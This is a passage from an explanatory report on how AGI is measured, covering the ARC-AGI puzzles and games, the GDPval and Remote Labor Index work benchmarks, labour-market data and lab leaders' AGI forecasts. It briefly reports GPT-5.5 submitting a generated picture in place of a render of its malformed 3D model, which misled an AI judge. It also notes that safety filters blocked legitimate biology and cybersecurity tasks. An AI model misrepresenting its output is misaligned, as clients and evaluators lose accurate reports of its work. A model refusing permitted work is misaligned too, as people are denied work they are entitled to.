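So far this is mostly a plan. The three profiles in the paper belong to invented systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which they are working with academics to fill. Tools also complicate testing. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its searching instead of its memory. Burnell and colleagues think testers will have to decide how to handle tools separately for each test.

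### ARC-AGI: how efficiently a system learns

With enough training data, a developer can give a system almost any skill, so in 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

Each puzzle in the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic concepts such as what an object is. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with rules that take several steps to work out. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, compared with thirty seconds for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026)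 reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper introducing the benchmark. The best team in that year's contest, which limited computing power, scored 24%. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. That December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that the contest's winning system, which can run offline, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles.

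ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a screen of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with at most a handful of keys and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on the number of moves, because a system that tries everything at random has not understood much. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI finishes in *a* moves, its score for the level is

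(*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the baseline is 30 moves, an AI that takes 60 scores 25%, and one that takes 300 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a model can compute for hours before a single move without losing points.

The foundation planned to stop an AI once it had made five times as many moves as a human, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A system that finished every level within that limit would score at least 4%, so scores below 1% meant the early models left many levels unfinished. In an analysis of 160 runs, described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7 noticed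 that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container first.

Scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
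| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The two columns come from a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead of cutting it off. Chollet, in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not software written for the benchmark.

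ARC Prize now publishes the two kinds of result separately. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and uses its developer's methods for managing long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that with reasoning effort set to "low", GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one.

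ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should pass in the standard setup, which is also the fairer way to compare companies. The adapted setup seems closer to the conditions for people, though, since human players keep their train of thought between moves. Success with software written for particular games is much weaker evidence of general ability. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder covered at the launch, Opus 4.6 with hand-built software scored 97.1% on a game the software's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

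About 500 members of the public took part in the human testing for ARC-AGI-3, each with a single attempt at a game. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people beat each one. It does not mean that a typical person could beat them all. At launch, The Decoder described the human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize was using the median number of moves among people who finished the level, which is easier to match. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledged that it had not.

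### Practice and contamination

Test scores are less informative when the test-taker has already seen the questions, a problem called contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for it by rewording questions or using similar new ones. Burnell and colleagues rely on private tasks and outside auditors.

Keeping the questions private does not stop a developer from training a model on very similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can work for grid puzzles. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few private puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the benchmark's first two versions, intentionally or not. As evidence, it notes that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's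 colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt did not mention it.

Something similar may have helped Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, since Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributed the ARC-AGI-3 improvement to better reasoning.

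Both could be true, because practice with puzzle games can make a model better at reasoning about puzzle games. But practice weakens the benchmark's claim to measure learning efficiency, because the count of moves starts when the system first sees a new game and leaves out however many thousands of similar games the model was trained on. Human players also bring years of experience, though probably far less of it with games like these. The scores least affected by such practice come from models that predate the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, those models all scored below 1%.

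### Tests designed for people

A psychologist can learn a good deal about a person from a vocabulary test that takes a few minutes, because people with large vocabularies tend to do well on other mental tests too. Researchers found this correlation by testing people, and it may not hold for machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person.

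Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies showing that many AI abilities rise together as developers use more computing power in training. This is some evidence that AI has a general factor of its own, but it does not show that a model that can repeat a list of digits has the abilities that usually go with that skill in people. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that passing a particular set of questions is usually necessary, but not sufficient, for having the ability the questions test.

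Burnell and colleagues call their list of faculties a starting point and expect AI to develop abilities that do not fit it. They also warn that a test may fail to isolate the faculty it is supposed to measure. Their framework considers only what a system can do, regardless of the mechanism. This approach suits tasks that matter in themselves. An assistant that forgets a customer's address has a defect, however its memory works. The approach is less suited to a task like alphabetising nonsense words, which matters only as a sign of some other ability.

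ARC-AGI has a similar problem. Its designers wanted to test reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines ARC-AGI-3 scores. A person sees a picture, while a model may have to interpret thousands of numbers. The Duke result is evidence against this, since Opus 4.6 handled the format well enough to score 97.1% on one game. If perception explains much of the early failure, the scores below 1% made those models' reasoning look worse than it was, and some of the later rise came from better perception.

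### Do high scores predict useful work?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. They want to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and note that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long jobs, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings with people. They admit that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and recommend that anyone deploying a system also test it on the actual work.

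The ARC Prize Foundation makes a stronger case for its own benchmarks. Scores on the first two versions rose sharply when reasoning models appeared, and the same models made AI coding tools commercially successful. Faisal reports that the foundation also sees the skills tested by ARC-AGI-3, such as planning and exploration, in the year's AI proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis. This suggests that the benchmarks measure abilities that matter outside the tests, but there are only a few cases, and the foundation drew the connection after the fact.

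A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 evidently did not make GPT-6.2 Astra the best assistant for everyone. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported user complaints alongside the score. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found the model more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. These are impressions rather than measurements.

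ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI either, because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The foundation designs each version around things that people can do and current AI cannot, so low scores at launch are almost guaranteed. These scores show that a gap between people and AI exists, but not how large it is, and a later score of 100% shows only that AI has caught up on the abilities that version tests.

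## Tests on paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", so the most direct test is to give AI systems work that employers and clients pay for. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 do this. GDPval, from OpenAI, compares AI systems' work on individual office tasks with that of experienced professionals. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

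### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including government and retail trade. In each sector, OpenAI picked about five occupations with the largest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. OpenAI used a language model to sort the tasks on the US Department of Labor's lists into digital and non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks.

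Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer from a price list, following World Health Organization standards. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them and based its first results on those.

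Another expert in the same occupation grades each task by ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison takes over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess the source of a piece because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the model's work as better than the professional's or equally good. Because ties count in the model's favour, a rate of 50% is slightly below parity. If 14% of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win 43% and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had a rate of 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so it won more than twice as often as it lost.

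The rate does not show how bad the losses are. OpenAI had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and they most often judged its work usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases the new expert preferred the model's version, which is consistent with experts agreeing with each other only 71% of the time.

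Somebody also has to check the work. Suppose a model takes *M* minutes, an expert needs *R* minutes to review the result and *H* minutes to do the task alone, and the model's work is good enough with probability *w*. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever it fails, the average time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 finished about 90 times as fast as a person, but with *w* at 39% the whole process took about 360 minutes, only 11% less than *H*. By the same formula, a model that always won would make the expert only about three and a half times as fast if review time stayed the same. Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviewing to get quicker with practice, but their calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

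By late April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI then left GDPval out of its September launch of GPT-6 Astra, where Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) found the omission odd, given how OpenAI defines AGI. With scores already near 85%, GDPval may have had little room left to show progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's results on other work benchmarks, including 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

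In November, OpenAI introduced an internal successor, GDPval v2, based on long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the original GDPval, and its *All evaluations* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 Elo points, 9 ahead of the next model. These points rank models against one another, so they do not show how the models compare with people.

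### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), researchers posted jobs on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and bought samples of past work. Each sample includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished product. The final 240 projects, chosen from 550, include some from outside Upwork. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. One brief is for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another is for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover.

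Three people compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether the AI succeeded. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

The best system in the first results of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* was an agent called Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Among failed projects, 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had technical faults such as corrupt files, though a project could have more than one of these problems.

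The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest so far, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the top rate as 16.1%. Some of the rise probably came from better test conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The ranking does not include GPT-6 Astra or any later model, so 15.8% may well understate what AI could do by December 2026.

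The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from the human evaluators. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at operating the software this requires. But the AI judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing them than for estimating how much work they can do.

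### Why the scores were so far apart

| Period | Best GDPval win-or-tie rate | Best Remote Labor Index automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| April to July 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The same model, GPT-5.5, scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap comes from the tests. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) say scores on the Remote Labor Index are low because its projects take people longer and because models are generally weaker at multimedia work than at text. GDPval is mostly research and writing, with results in text or office files. The Remote Labor Index leans toward 3D models, video, design and audio, because evaluators had to be able to judge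 the results in a web viewer. Models also could not use Photoshop and some other standard programs, which do not run on the Linux computers used for the test.

A system can also fail in more ways on a whole project. A GDPval task usually produces a single file, while a freelance project may need several that are consistent with each other. Some AI systems failed at this by drawing a house that looked different from one view to the next. Project length may matter less than Brand and Burnham thought, since the Center for AI Safety later found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer on the Remote Labor Index, although they did on GDPval.

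The standards differ too. A model can win a GDPval comparison with seriously flawed work if the professional's version is worse on balance. A client is unlikely to accept an advertisement that stops halfway through, however good the drawing is. But client acceptance is not always the stricter test, since much of the work that lost on GDPval was usable and a client might have paid for it. So the kind of work probably explains more of the gap than the standard does.

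Both benchmarks are easier than most jobs in one respect, because the instructions contain nearly all the information needed for the task. OpenAI tested how much this helps by cutting its prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, requires models to find the context they need for each task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance assignment in which the system has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with only 12%, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in areas such as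 biology and cybersecurity. The filters are less likely to explain the zeros in law, so those scores suggest that models have trouble with messy office work as well as with video and 3D design. The 12% would be easier to interpret next to a score for human professionals on the same assignments.

### What people use AI for

Usage records add to benchmark results by showing what people ask AI to do. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* reports an analysis of more than 800,000 messages from ChatGPT users in the United States. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work-related messages were about tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. For example, a salesperson might explore customer data without waiting for an analyst. Among messages specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%. These figures imply that only about 39% of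 work messages were specific to any occupation.

People therefore seem to use ChatGPT heavily for tasks outside their own expertise. This is weak evidence that AI outperforms experts. A shop owner who asks ChatGPT to review a contract may be choosing between that and no review, and may not be able to tell whether the answer is good. Message counts also don't show whether people used the answers.

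OpenAI's own researchers delegate much more. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* reports that AI agents there put in 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday in September 2026. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

### Effects on jobs and productivity

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for early effects on employment, because a client who no longer needs a translator can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (Axios, June 2025) reported Upwork data showing that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while demand for AI-related work grew.

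Later figures show larger changes. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Upwork's managers said that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. Early in 2026, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production was 90% higher than a year earlier, but average income per contract was 13% lower. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. This may be consistent with the lower income per contract, since the two findings cover different groups of projects.

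These counts do not separate AI from other causes, such as a weak economy. A working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Clients may see less reason to pay for an expert when AI can help a cheaper freelancer do the work. These findings cover only one fast-moving part of the labour market, and salaried jobs may not have changed as much.

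Evidence about productivity is harder to find, partly because output statistics miss many of the benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it, a benefit that GDP leaves out. It also reports that about 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure may not reflect use at work, because someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes could count as an adopter.

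### Why adoption can lag ability

Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change their procedures and governments their rules. For this reason, Patwardhan and colleagues test ability directly instead of waiting for economic statistics. An insurer might keep its claims department for years after a machine could do the job better, while it replaces software and negotiates with regulators.

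People can also adopt AI for work it does worse than humans. Someone who used to pay $200 for a translation may accept a worse one because it is free. Falling demand for translators therefore does not prove that AI translates better than they do, and employment in insurance could stay steady even if AI can process claims.

The charter's requirement that AI "outperform humans" at most valuable work is about ability, so AGI could arrive before visibly affecting employment. If AGI instead means that machines do most of the work, its date also depends on decisions by managers, regulators and customers.

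There may be no particular day on which AI reaches human-level performance on most tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers to measure AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that performance improved gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few areas.

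In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, expected AI to complement workers and change the tasks in their jobs, which would make its effect on employment hard to track.

### What the tests leave out

Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of all US wages. GDPval covers only part of their work. It leaves out non-digital tasks, which can make up to 40% of the tasks in an occupation, and tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten know-how or communication with other people. Even a perfect score would therefore not directly show that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, though a system that good would probably do well in other office jobs too.

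The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Its 240 projects cost clients $143,991 in total, which is hard to convert into a share of the economy. It excludes tutoring, which needs a live client, and search engine optimisation, which takes too long to show results. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web viewer. AI is good at programming, so the index may understate how much freelance work AI can do.

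Neither benchmark includes physical work, which is most of what builders, cooks and nurses do, or months of work with colleagues whose plans keep changing. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that isolated projects cannot capture meetings or how people slowly build a client's trust. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with near-perfect scores would change office jobs more than replace them, and that people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

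Accountability is harder to classify. A house buyer who hires a surveyor is paying partly for someone who will be responsible if the roof falls in. If taking responsibility is part of the work, comparing a surveyor's report with a machine's can't test it, and a machine may be unable to do it until the law changes. Morris and colleagues would probably treat accountability as a legal obstacle, which their definition ignores, so the machine would only need to produce a good enough report.

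## What lab leaders and prominent researchers have predicted

The people who run AI labs see models in training, before benchmark testers can use them. Several of these leaders expect AGI within three years or think it has more or less arrived. They do not all use the same term or definition, and none of the statements below includes a probability.

| Speaker | Date | Term | Definition or criterion | Predicted arrival | Stated confidence |
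|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | AGI | A system Altman would call AGI, especially one that invents new things | By the end of 2026 | Firm |
| Mark Chen, OpenAI | August 2026 | AGI | None of his own | No date; about 80% of the way there | None |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI | Emphasis on using a computer as a person does | About now | "Not unreasonable" |
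| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | "It's soon" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, among other conditions | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Could" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AGI | Smarter than the smartest human | 2025 or 2026 | "Probably" |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | February 2026 | Human-level performance | Most professional tasks | 2027 | Firm |
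| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | By August 2025 | Full general intelligence | None | None | Committed to building it |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | 2024 | AGI | None | In two, five or ten years | Certain only that it will come within our lifetimes |

### Altman, Chen and Brockman

Altman's forecast comes from *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a TIME magazine article based on interviews with OpenAI's leaders. According to the news site Infobae, Altman expected OpenAI to have a system by the end of 2026 that he would consider AGI. If OpenAI kept the system internal, nobody outside the company could check his judgment.

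Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated in the same interviews that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. The figure describes progress, not the probability of success. It is of limited use because nobody has a scale for measuring that progress, and the remaining 20% could take longer than all the work so far.

Altman now seems to care more about discovery than about the paid work in OpenAI's charter. Axios (2026) reported that he expected Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, to be the first model to invent new things that matter, and that he called this "a very AGI-like thing". In a demonstration for TIME, 16 AI agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, worked on the parts, and combined the results into a possible proof. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the more modest goal of automating the work of a junior AI researcher. He said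 that Astra could already take an idea for an experiment, write the code, run it and report the results.

Altman's statements about AGI have varied. At a conference in December 2024, Heath reported, he guessed that it would come "sooner than most people in the world think and it will matter much less". A month later, he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030. Altman then suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, according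 to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In February 2026, he thought that superintelligence could be two years away, according to NDTV.

Within about six months, Altman predicted human-level AI or something beyond it for 2030, said it had already arrived, and then predicted it for 2028. It seems more likely that he was using different definitions than that his expectations changed so quickly. By September 2026 he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on another podcast, while still saying it was "sort of" here or at least close. Information Age, an Australian computing magazine, quotes him as preferring to talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

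Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less dismissive of the term. In April 2026, he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI" and that he considered the question settled. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman had once expected a single big moment, but said AGI had come in bits and pieces.

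Brockman's main reason was Astra's skill at using a computer. For two years, developers had needed to write a connector for each program they wanted an AI to use. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard can use almost any program a person can. This suggests that the model can do a wide range of tasks, but it is little evidence of how well it does them. Brockman was vague about which model would count as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". At the briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

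### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. News reports in October made much of how quickly his forecast was shrinking. The change looks smaller once each estimate is converted into calendar years:

| Date of statement | Estimate | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
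| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The December figure comes from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The April and June figures come from the Chinese news site The Paper, and the May figure comes from Aperture's notes on Hassabis's interviews. The latest comes from a Wall Street Journal profile, reprinted in Mint as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, in which Hassabis said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

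Between June and October, the early end of Hassabis's range moved forward by about eight months and the late end by about twenty. The change since December is much larger. But the October forecast gives nearly the same dates as the one from January 2025, so he has partly returned to an earlier view. Kanchwala also notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that news outlets disagree about what Hassabis's earlier estimates were.

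Hassabis has been more consistent about what AGI means, which is a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind. In January 2026, he rejected the idea that AGI had already been reached and thought one or two breakthroughs were still missing, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). In April, he listed several gaps: models did not keep learning from experience, lost track of information over long tasks, and made elementary reasoning mistakes despite solving hard mathematics problems. He also doubted that the output of dozens of agents running for 40 hours had yet justified the effort.

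Hassabis wants AGI to be able to make discoveries on the scale of Einstein's. His "Einstein test" is to train a system only on what physicists knew in 1901, then see whether it comes up with Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity. Kanchwala describes a version in which the system is trained on physics up to 1911 and has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This version is probably harder, because other physicists had found much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, while general relativity took Einstein years of work with geometry that few physicists knew.

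Either version would be difficult to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1901 than exists on the modern internet, so a model might fail simply because it had too little to learn from. If a few later pages slipped into the training data, it might pass by repeating them. Almost every human would fail too, and a system could do nearly all the work of the world's accountants, programmers and physicists without matching Einstein's best few weeks of work.

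Altman and Hassabis both want AI to invent things, but Altman's standard is lower. Astra helped improve a known result about the gaps between prime numbers. That might count as a new thing that matters, but it is nothing like relativity. Even a proof of a famous old conjecture would not clearly satisfy Hassabis, who has said that AGI should be able to come up with conjectures as well as prove existing ones. For example, he asks whether an AI could have invented Go, rather than just played it brilliantly.

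A model might regularly discover and prove original theorems but be unable to retain what it learned from one day to the next. Altman could reasonably call it AGI, but it would not qualify by Hassabis's definition, because learning from experience is part of human cognition. The two could therefore agree about everything this model can do and how fast AI will improve, and still give dates for AGI two or three years apart.

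### Amodei and "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. He defined it in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as a system with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
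- It can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together, like human colleagues.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Some of the conditions concern cost and computing power more than intelligence, so a single brilliant model that was too expensive to copy would not qualify, although it might well be AGI.

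Amodei thought at the time that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. At Davos in January 2025, he expected AI that was "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, so by early 2028 at the latest. In June 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That range, mid-2027 to mid-2028, is about five months later than the one he gave at Davos. The two forecasts don't describe the AI in identical terms, but Amodei's timeline has been much steadier than Altman's or Hassabis's.

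Definitions explain less of the gap between Amodei and Hassabis. Amodei's standard is very high, yet his date is about a year earlier than Hassabis's. The wording could still explain part of the difference, since Amodei's "powerful AI" only has to excel in "most" fields and does not explicitly have to keep learning after training. But the two probably also disagree about how soon researchers will fix the weaknesses that Hassabis lists.

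### Musk, Microsoft, Meta and Chinese labs

In 2024, Musk expected AI "smarter than the smartest human" within two years. His date was among the earliest, even though his standard was among the highest. A higher standard should take longer to meet, so differences in definition can't fully explain the differences in dates, and he evidently expected faster progress than other people did.

People at Microsoft have used several standards for AGI. Its researchers saw "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4 (Fortune, 2025), while its chief executive, Satya Nadella, prefers 10% economic growth as the benchmark. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. His standard is close to OpenAI's charter definition but leaves out manual work. His prediction goes further than most forecasts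 about ability, because he also expected AI to automate most desk tasks in that time.

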